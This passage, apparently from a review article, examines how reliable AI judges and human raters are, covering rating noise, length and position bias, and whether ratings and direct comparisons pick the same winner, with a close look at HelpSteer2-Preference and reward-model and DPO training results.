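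Other studies report very different amounts of noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the judges checked summaries for factual consistency and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared chatbot conversations. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score in all five runs for 86–90% of answers on a factual list task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that single ratings change with the random seed.

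Much of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, at least in principle. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), judges at this setting agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. Some noise can remain even in recent models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), judges repeatedly graded Thai bar exam essays from 0 to 10 at temperature 0. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

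A judge's repeated scores can be identical even if the judge is inconsistent, because some services store a response and return it when they receive the same request again. In Anand's experiment, this initially happened for 99.8% of the repeated ratings and made the random error look like zero.

Setting the temperature to 0 also does little for accuracy, because the answer a judge then repeats may be wrong. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling, each judge's accuracy on the summary task fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. For each judge, the drop was no larger than about one standard deviation of its separate runs, though they describe it as a trade-off between consistency and performance. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

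### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging $k$ ratings of each response reduces the variance of the random error to $1/k$ of its original size, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging does not reduce a bias that recurs in every rating.

Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to the longer of two equally good responses, and each rating also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With one rating each, the longer response scores higher about 64% of the time. With 25 ratings each, the standard deviation of the score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.17 points, and the longer response scores higher about 96% of the time. Averaging reduces the random error but not the length bias, so the judge favors the longer response more consistently even though the two are equally good.

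*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that two AI judges scored consistently but agreed poorly with people. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the responses and Qwen to 92.3%, yet their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama also scored responses 23 points too high on average. Subtracting one score from another would cancel that average bias, but the low correlation means many margins would still be wrong. Both judges are small and old by current standards, so stronger judges should agree with people better.

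A judge tends to make the same mistakes in repeated verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that errors in repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Averaging scores from several judges can reduce the effect of their biases if those biases differ. When Anand averaged groups of two or three judges, the variance from judges' individual preferences for particular systems fell almost exactly as the $1/k$ rule predicts. But Zhu and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Rao and Callison-Burch asked language models to judge the cases where one classifier had made its most confident mistakes. The models gave the same wrong answer as the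 classifier 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were unrelated.

AI judges can also share an interpretation that some people reject. On one question in the Thai bar exam study, the grading rules didn't say how much to deduct when an essay reached the right answer without citing the decisive law. Two examiners gave such essays 6–8 points and the third gave 1–2. None of the 26 AI judges consistently scored in the third examiner's range. The stricter grade may not be right, but an average of all 26 judges wouldn't show that a qualified examiner graded this way.

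The evidence on length bias is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that AI judges give longer responses higher ratings, overall and on each attribute. In Anand's data, length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems on public benchmarks. A longer response may also be more complete, so these correlations don't measure bias alone. Yang and colleagues ran a better test by padding responses with a fixed, harmless string. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias.

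By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relation between length and verdicts when 21 judges compared two responses directly, with every correlation below 0.011. Length may matter less in direct comparisons than in separate ratings, but the studies also used different judges and prompts. Developers who rely on ratings should test their own judge for length bias, for example with padded copies of the same response.

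Style can also bias scores, because a judge may reward a confident tone or neat formatting in every run. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that the usual precautions, such as using several judges and swapping the order of responses, don't remove biases that all the judges share.

### When raters use different scales

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only each rater's ranking and discarding the scores loses useful information, even when leniency can't be removed and every rater stretches the scale differently.

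In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives better items higher scores but may otherwise use the scale in any way. Neither reviewer scores both items, so neither provides a ranking, and anyone relying only on rankings has to guess which item is better.

When two reviewers each score a different item, picking the item with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. Suppose a strict reviewer would give the better item a 3 and the worse one a 2, while a lenient reviewer would give them a 9 and a 7. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, and if the items are assigned at random, it is the worse item half the time. Wang and Shah show that every deterministic rule for picking the better item fails to beat guessing for some pair of reviewers.

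The size of the gap depends on which reviewer gets the better item. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 3 and 7, so the worse item scores higher by 4. If the lenient reviewer gets it, the scores are 9 and 2, so the better item scores higher by 7. When one reviewer always scores higher than the other, the gap is always wider when the better item gets the higher score.

Wang and Shah use this in a randomized rule. It picks the higher-scored item with probability

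$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2},$$

where $g$ is the gap and $w$ is any function that rises with $g$ and stays between 0 and 1, such as $g/(1+g)$. In the example, a gap of 4 gives a 90% chance of picking the higher score, which is wrong, and a gap of 7 gives a 93.75% chance, which is right. The rule therefore succeeds 10% of the time in the first case and 93.75% in the second, or 51.9% overall. The advantage is small, but Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing whatever scales the reviewers use.

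The result extends to rankings of many items. If each reviewer scores two items and every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings. Scores help because they give some evidence about items that no reviewer compared directly.

The randomized rule that gives this protection is less accurate than picking the higher score when reviewers share the same scale. Picking the higher score would then always be right, but the randomized rule sometimes picks the lower one. In one simulation with well-calibrated reviewers, a version of the rule made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing. When one reviewer added a point to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors, while always picking the higher score did no better than chance.

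The theorem fits HelpSteer's separately rated responses better than UltraFeedback, where one judge scored all four responses and its ranking was already available. The fit is still inexact because Wang and Shah assume that better items always score higher, while responses of different quality can get the same score on HelpSteer's five-point scale. They also had peer review in mind rather than quick crowdsourced ratings, where scores and rankings may conflict.

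Wang and Shah's rule closely resembles the soft labels that some developers derive from rating gaps. If $w(g)$ is $\tanh(g/2)$, the rule picks the higher-scored response with probability $\sigma(g)$, which is the soft label for a gap of $g$ when $k$ is 1. Training on that soft label has the same expected loss as training on a winner drawn by the rule. Their proof therefore gives some support for trusting wider gaps more, even when raters' scales are unknown. It doesn't show how fast that trust should grow, because it holds for any increasing function $w$.

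## Whether ratings and direct comparisons pick the same winner

Coarse scales and noisy raters can change which response wins, as well as the size of the margin. Researchers can measure how often this happens by collecting ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses and checking whether both methods pick the same winner. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic test of this kind. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated each response by itself from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of responses in separate calls. Crowdworkers also rated and compared the responses in 500 of the pairs.

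The two methods disagreed in 58.0% of GPT-3.5's 42,000 pairs and in 59.4% of the human ones. If every verdict were either A or B, this would be worse than flipping a coin. But both methods also allowed ties, which caused most of the disagreement:

| Result | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give a tie | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Both name the same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
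| They name opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

When ratings and direct comparisons both produced a winner, the winners matched in 62% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 66% of the human pairs, so they differed at least a third of the time. Across all pairs, opposite winners are much rarer than the 60% figure suggests, but only because ties are so common.

Overall agreement was also close to chance. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons matched in 42% of pairs, compared with the 38% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and winners. For people, the figures were 41% and 33%.

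Rating gaps were slightly wider when the ratings and the direct comparison favored the same response. The two ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when humans chose the higher-rated response in the comparison, and by 1.28 points when they chose the lower-rated one. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 1.22 and 1.12.

### Where the disagreement came from

Of the 26 crowdworkers, 13 rated responses and the other 13 compared them, so the human result mixes differences between methods with differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed when they all made comparisons, and got 62.7%. That figure includes half a point for each case where only one of the two judgments was a tie, but the 40.6% agreement between human ratings and comparisons does not. Under the half-point rule, ratings and comparisons score 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%.

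People who rated therefore agreed with people who compared about as often as the comparers agreed with each other. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 63.1% comes from pooling three people's judgments on each side, which should raise agreement, while the 62.7% comes from checking one person against three. Ordinary disagreement between people could still explain much of the human result.

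It can't explain the GPT-3.5 result, because one model gave both kinds of judgment. However, GPT-3.5's prompt made it choose one response from each pair, so it couldn't rate them as equal. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened in 47.1% of pairs. Nearly half of the comparisons used to check the ratings were therefore inconsistent.

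The human ties are also hard to interpret. The researchers asked people comparing responses to use the "equal" option sparingly, but raters were free to give two responses the same score. The researchers also rounded the average of three people's ratings to a whole number when they measured agreement between raters. If they did the same here, rounding created some of the ties.

Some disagreements seem to come from the method itself. In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about "peeling", with strict rules on how to use two characters' names. Neither response followed the rules. Raters, who saw one response at a time, listed the broken rules and gave the first response a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The raters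 checked each response against the instruction, while the two people who preferred the second looked for something that set the responses apart.

Bansal and colleagues also showed both responses together and asked for a rating of each. The preferences derived from these joint ratings disagreed with those derived from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. UltraFeedback's attribute scores came from joint rating and HelpSteer's from separate rating, so the two datasets may differ in more than their raters and scales. The test doesn't show whether joint or separate ratings agree more with direct comparisons.

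### Stronger judges

GPT-3.5 is an old judge, and better ones might be more consistent. In a smaller test by Bansal and colleagues, disagreement fell from 58% with GPT-3.5 to 50% with GPT-4. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen newer judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. They also counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the result of a comparison.

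| Judge | Scores match comparisons, easy / hard | Verdict changes with order, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% / 41.5% | 14.3% / 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% / 32.5% | 7.2% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.9% / 35.1% | 11.5% / 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% / 40.3% | 22.1% / 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.1% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 46.7% |

On the hard set, every judge's scores and comparisons match less than 50% of the time. Even unrelated methods would match about half the time if both always picked a winner, so ties must count as mismatches here, and the low figures don't mean that scores and comparisons usually pick opposite winners. The figures are also a poor measure of a judge's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most stable comparisons of all thirteen judges, yet on the hard set its scores and comparisons matched less often than Llama 3.1 8B's, probably because Gemini gave many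 good answers the same score.

*TrustJudge* also defines a measure of such conflicts between scores and comparisons, but neither kind of conflict rate can show which method was right. That requires separate reference labels. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 7,000 pairs of responses with reference labels and had GPT-5 both score the responses from 0 to 100 and compare them directly. Scores tied in 59.8% of the pairs and comparisons in 3.9%. Counting each tie as half right, the scores matched the reference 60.5% of the time and the comparisons 80.6%.

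In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 scored the two responses equally although the reference favoured one. When it compared the responses in these pairs directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of them and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when it had scored both the same. When its scores differed, the higher-scored response was the reference winner in 75.2% of pairs, which suggests that ties were a bigger problem than wrong winners. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the task easier for both methods, and the reference labels are only a proxy for quality.

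Direct comparisons don't always match labels better than preferences derived from ratings, though. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted judges' scores into pairwise preferences, then tested both these and the judges' direct comparisons against the same labels. It found no significant difference overall between the two methods (p = 0.073 and 0.188 in two sets of pairs). Some judges gave every response the same score, which made their derived preferences useless. But when Qwen 2.5 72B judged coherence, its derived preferences agreed with the labels more than its direct comparisons did (kappa of 0.353 versus 0.245).

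### Position bias in comparisons

An AI judge's position bias changes the winner only when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose a judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first. If A is a full point better than B, A wins in both orders. If A is only 0.2 points better, it wins by 0.7 when it comes first and loses by 0.3 when it comes second.

This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that swapping the order changed far more verdicts in the hard set. Human verdicts weren't much steadier, changing in 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. A different person judged each order, so these figures also include disagreement between people.

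Yagubyan found that many pairs with almost identical average scores still produced unstable winners when the same judges had to choose. The forced choice hid how little evidence of a difference the scores gave. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that the close comparisons that account for most inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. The inconsistency is therefore less of a concern for someone ranking models than for someone training on the labels. A developer who shows each pair in only one order and trains with the plain Bradley–Terry loss would give full weight to many labels that depend on position.

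Judging each pair in both orders removes most of this problem, but it doesn't stop a judge from applying different standards to different pairs. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them in every comparison, order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1%. Rating prompts usually have this advantage already, since they give the judge the same written criteria for every response.

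### Superficial differences

Seeing two responses side by side might also make a judge pay too much attention to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on MT-Bench responses with four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They had another model rewrite the response a judge had originally rejected to be more assertive, complex or flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time in direct comparisons but only 9% of the time when the judge scored each response from 1 to 7.

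This difference probably overstates the advantage of scores. A verdict counted as flipped only if the rewritten response won outright, so a change from a loss to a tie didn't count, and scores tie much more often than comparisons. When both responses followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, the judges' scores tied in 85–93% of pairs, while their comparisons tied in only 2–7%. A judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Also, not every flip is a mistake, since a reader of an open-ended answer may reasonably prefer a more confident one.

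In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three of a prompt's formatting instructions with one that broke some of them, then made the worse response more assertive. The judges had to consider only the formatting, which a program could check, so there was a correct answer. The added assertiveness made the two larger judges much less accurate in direct comparisons, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions, but their scores remained about as accurate as before. Ratings were therefore more reliable here even though there was a real difference to detect. It's less clear that this would hold for stronger judges, or for qualities that can't be checked against a list.

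Direct comparisons can also contradict each other. On UltraFeedback data, Llama 3 70B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of the cases tested, and the 8B model did so in 10.8%. Preferences derived from ratings can't contradict each other this way because each response has a single score. This makes them easier to turn into a ranking, though the ranking can still be wrong.

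### UltraFeedback's check against people

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human comparisons. Three students compared the responses in 400 pairs and could call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another only about 56% of the time. With three possible verdicts, random agreement would be 33%.

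Only 100 of the 400 pairs behind the 59.7% came from UltraFeedback. The other 300 came from three benchmarks on which the team had asked GPT-4 directly which response was better, so most of this check seems to concern GPT-4's comparisons rather than its ratings. The 59.7% is therefore not the accuracy of UltraFeedback's derived preferences, and the paper doesn't give a separate result for those pairs. A separate result would be imprecise anyway, because the margin of error with 100 pairs is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

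GPT-4 may have agreed with the majority more than with individuals because a majority vote cancels some of each student's mistakes. By the same logic, testing a rating method against a single person's comparisons makes it look worse than it is.

### Effects on trained models

If ratings and comparisons reward different qualities, models trained on them should differ. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. Judges decided whether the chosen response was better than one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

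When people compared the responses directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2% and the comparison-trained one to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model gained 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one 4.3. The paper concludes that each method of evaluation favours models trained on the same kind of feedback. For human evaluators, the evidence supports this only for direct comparisons, because the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to mean much with 553 instructions.

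The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. It also held in a control experiment that matters more for derived preferences. In the main experiment, the ratings-trained model had learned to predict the scores themselves, so the difference might have come from the training loss. The control converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same Bradley–Terry loss:

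| Evaluation by GPT-3.5 | Trained on direct comparisons | Trained on derived preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 47.3% | 45.0% |
| Ratings | 42.0% | 46.0% |

Preferences derived from ratings did fairly well here, considering that 57.4% of the rating pairs were ties and were dropped before training. But GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and did the final evaluation, so each reward model may have learned the quirks of the GPT-3.5 prompt that produced its labels. A developer who tests a model only with the kind of feedback it was trained on, whether ratings or comparisons, is likely to overestimate the improvement.

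### What experiments on people found

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that ratings don't necessarily contain as much information as direct comparisons, even though two ratings can be converted into a comparison, because people may make different errors when they rate than when they compare. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether the errors are the same, using seven tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 crowdworkers to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

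| Task | Error in direct comparisons | Error in converted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task, but the advantage varied a lot. It was largest for distances between cities, where the converted numbers were barely better than guessing. The advantage was only 2 points for taglines and 5 for search results, the tasks most similar to chatbot responses. These two tasks had no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers.

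Workers who compared also finished sooner, taking a median of 251 seconds for the taglines, while those who rated took 342. However, the response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) imply that each comparer judged five pairs of taglines, while each rater scored all ten. That works out to about 50 seconds per comparison and 34 per rating. For search results, it was about 10 seconds and 9. Because each comparison covered two items, comparing was still quicker per item.

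Survey researchers have studied the similar choice between ratings and rankings. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) found that the two methods put people's values in a similar order for the sample as a whole but implied different underlying patterns among those values. Agreement on the overall order can therefore hide disagreement about individual cases, so a method that ranks models well can still produce poor training pairs. Suppose that on a 100-prompt test, ratings favour model X on prompts 1 to 60 and model Y on the rest, while direct comparisons favour X only on prompts 41 to 100. Both methods give X a 60% win rate but pick the same winner on only 20 prompts.

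Survey research doesn't settle which method is better either. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) presented evidence that ratings were the more valid measure.

### When each method gives more information

Shah and colleagues also worked out how accurately each method can recover the quality of $d$ items from $n$ judgments. If ratings have noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the best achievable squared error per item is

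$$\frac{d\,\sigma_r^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons with noise $\sigma_c$, they assumed a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed noise, and showed that the error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how widely the items' qualities range relative to the noise, and is never above 1/4. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so, once there are enough judgments, collecting more of them doesn't change which method is better. The relative noise decides it.

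The bounds are too loose to give a practical threshold. They guarantee that comparisons are better if $\sigma_c$ is less than about a ninth of $\sigma_r$, and that ratings are better if $\sigma_c$ is more than 70 times $\sigma_r$, but they don't settle which is better in between. The model also leaves out lenient raters, ceiling effects and rounding, all of which make real ratings worse.

When Shah and colleagues combined five workers' answers per method, comparisons ordered the items more accurately than ratings did in all three tasks they analysed. For distances between cities, comparisons also gave much better estimates of the items' relative sizes, with a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for ratings. For spelling mistakes, the errors were almost equal (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for ratings). Comparisons can therefore be used to estimate the size of a difference as well as its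 direction, but only when several people judge overlapping pairs.

With an AI judge, the better method also depends on the number of responses. Rating two responses takes two calls, as does comparing them in both orders, and Landesberg's results favour the comparison. But larger sets need more comparisons, which may not be worth their cost. When Landesberg accounted for the full token cost of choosing the best of four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

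Comparisons are most useful when two responses get the same score but the judge consistently prefers one, whichever is shown first. Ratings are more useful when the criteria are explicit, when style might distract the judge, or when a developer needs to compare responses to different prompts. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. For preference data, where correct answers are rare, a developer could have several people compare a sample of the rated pairs in both orders, and count rating ties separately from pairs where the two methods pick opposite winners. Rating ties are a reason to use a finer scale or collect more ratings. If the methods often pick opposite winners when the ratings are far apart, the ratings are measuring something other than what people prefer.

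## HelpSteer2-Preference: the same responses rated and compared

A researcher needs both ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses to check whether a derived margin matches the stated strength of preference. NVIDIA collected both for HelpSteer2 but at first released only the ratings. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues released the comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference, which probably allows the most direct test of derived margins so far.

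After rating both responses from 0 to 4, annotators chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't call the responses equal, but they could reject both, for example when each gave the wrong time in Singapore.

The guidelines tied each preference strength to particular kinds of flaw. "Slightly better" was for responses that followed the instructions equally well and were equally accurate, but differed in clarity or formatting. "Much better" applied when only one response was correct, or when only one followed all the instructions. In one example, the prompt asked for a list marked with lower-case letters. One response used capitals and also made false claims about respiration, so the other was much better. The guidelines told annotators who saw no difference to prefer the shorter response.

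### From raw comparisons to 7,118 pairs

Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues coded their answers from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), skipping 0. As with the ratings, they averaged the three closest answers and dropped pairs where these three differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of pairs. They then rounded each average to a whole number and excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

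Agreement between annotators (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 after the team removed outliers and disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after it removed the zeros. Much of this increase again comes from discarding disagreement.

The raw figure is only slightly higher than the 0.465 for helpfulness ratings at the start of HelpSteer2's collection. But a margin derived from two ratings combines the errors of both, so stated preference strength is probably less noisy, unless most of the disagreement about ratings came from differences in how lenient the annotators were.

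The filtering rules also leave only pairs in which all the kept annotators chose the same winner. Because there is no 0 option, two annotators who choose different winners are at least 2 points apart. The kept answers can therefore disagree on the winner only if all of them are "slightly better", as in 1, 1 and −1. That average rounds to 0, so the pair is removed.

### Rating gaps against stated strengths

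Across all the pairs, including those that rounded to 0, the difference in helpfulness had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. The published percentages also allow a rough breakdown of how often each method produced a winner:

| | Overall preference for one response | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings differ | 66% | 7% |
| Helpfulness ratings equal | 12% | 15% |

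Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can distinguish responses that share a rating on a five-point scale.

That may be true, but 45.5% is weaker evidence than it seems. If three annotators all chose "slightly better" but picked the direction at random, all three would agree 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and the team would keep those three answers. HelpSteer2's responses had 3.41 annotators on average. If the comparisons had the same average, with either three or five annotators per pair, random choices would look consistent in about 40% of pairs. The instruction to prefer the shorter response could also produce agreement where annotators saw no difference in quality.

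Conversely, 7% of pairs have different ratings but no overall preference. A developer deriving pairs from the ratings would pick a winner for each of these, although the annotators who compared the responses couldn't agree on one. These pairs make up about a tenth of those the ratings would produce.

Stronger preferences also tended to come with larger rating gaps. The gap was 1 for 58.0% of slight preferences and 3 or 4 for 93.4% of strong preferences, so HelpSteer2's derived margins contain some information about preference strength.

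These percentages are calculated within each stated preference strength, but a developer with only ratings has to infer the strength from the gap. Suppose 100 pairs are labeled "much better" and 100 "better", and the ratings differ by 3 or 4 in 93 of the first group and 60 of the second. Of the 153 pairs with gaps that wide, only 93 (61%) are labeled "much better".

### How much of the correlation is about strength

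The correlation of 0.90 uses signed numbers, which are negative when the first response wins and positive when the second does. Two measures that give the same winners will therefore correlate even if they give different preference strengths.

Suppose ratings and comparisons always pick the same winner, and each response wins half the time. The rating gap $g$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the stated strength $s$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and neither helps to predict the other. The signed correlation is still

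$$\frac{E[g]\,E[s]}{\sqrt{E[g^2]\,E[s^2]}} = \frac{2.5 \times 2}{\sqrt{7.5 \times 4.67}} \approx 0.85.$$

Ties at the rates in the table above lower this number to about 0.74, so agreement on the winner could account for much of the 0.90.

Correlating the absolute values would isolate strength from direction. In the example without ties, that correlation is 0. On the real data, it would be worth calculating it a second time without the pairs that tie on either measure, since matching zeros also raise the correlation. NVIDIA's public files contain the ratings and preferences needed for this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that the training file has 8,677 comparisons before ties are removed, so about 1,900 of them are ties.

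Even a high correlation between absolute values would need careful interpretation, because the same people gave both judgments in one sitting. Someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 1 is unlikely to call the first "slightly better". An annotator who misses a factual error will probably overrate the response and then also prefer it, so the two measures will agree because of the same mistake.

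A rough calculation suggests that this happened. If two measures have independent errors, their correlation can't be higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The agreement of 0.843 implies a reliability of about 0.94 for an average of three stated preferences, and the earlier, optimistic reliability estimate for HelpSteer2's rating gaps was 0.84. With these values, the correlation could be at most about 0.89, or about 0.58 using the agreement figures from before filtering. These limits assume a correlation of 0.5 between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, so they could be off. But the observed correlation of 0.90 is hard to explain without some shared errors.

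Averaging also makes the match look closer than it would for one person's judgments. Both the ratings and the preferences are averages of the annotators' most similar answers, and Wang and colleagues had already removed the most disputed cases from each. They had also designed HelpSteer2's sequential rating so that a much better response would get a much higher score.

HelpSteer and UltraFeedback lack these advantages because each response has only one rater. HelpSteer2-Preference therefore shows how well derived margins can match stated strength under good conditions. The match is likely to be worse elsewhere.

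### Training reward models on each kind of label

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the stated preferences using the plain, margin and scaled losses. They started some from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model. Others started from a regression model, which they had already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings themselves. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Starting point | Score before preference training | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
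|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model ("from scratch") | – | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression model | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from scratch (first row) and by 1.0 when it started from the regression model (second row), so stated preference strength seems useful as a weight. The margin loss tied with the plain loss in the first row and beat it by 0.3 points in the second. In the first row, the margin loss scored higher on safety (94.6, compared with 90.5 for the plain loss) but lower on reasoning (94.8, compared with 97.9).

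The regression model was trained on neither comparisons nor derived pairs, but it scored 93.0, slightly higher than the best score from comparisons alone. On this benchmark, the ratings were about as useful as the comparisons when a model was trained to predict them directly. Any weakness of derived pairs may come from converting ratings into pairs rather than from the ratings themselves.

The team also converted HelpSteer2's ratings into pairs and trained on them with the scaled loss, starting from the regression model. The resulting model scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 for stated preferences. But this test puts derived pairs at a disadvantage, because the regression model had already learned the ratings they came from, whereas the stated preferences gave it new information. Training on the derived pairs left the scores for chat, hard chat and safety unchanged and lowered reasoning from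 95.8 to 95.6.

A fairer test would train on derived pairs from scratch. Wang and colleagues mention early experiments in which derived pairs produced comparatively weak Bradley–Terry models, but their published comparison starts from the regression model.

The difference of 0.8 points is also small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point, although two models tested on the same tasks will share some of that error. Small changes to the data had effects of similar size:

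| Change to the stated-preference data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench | 93.3 |
| Restored the pairs with the most disagreement | 92.7 |
| Also used every annotation instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

The last two scores are lower than the 92.9 from derived pairs. Stated preferences therefore did better than derived pairs only after heavy filtering, although the ratings used to derive those pairs had been filtered similarly.

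The team used RewardBench both to select models and to measure them. For each type of model, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions from each run, and reported the one with the highest score. Each result is therefore the best of up to twelve, which raises all the scores, and part of a 0.8-point difference could be due to luck in the selection.

### Training chat models with DPO

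The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly on each kind of pair with DPO:

| Training data and loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Derived pairs, plain | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Stated preferences, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Stated preferences, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Stated preferences, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

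With the plain loss, training on stated preferences gave scores 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval and 5.1 higher on Arena Hard than training on derived pairs. The two AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of 1.7 and 1.4, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Derived pairs lowered the model's scores on both benchmarks, while stated preferences raised its AlpacaEval score and lowered its Arena Hard score.

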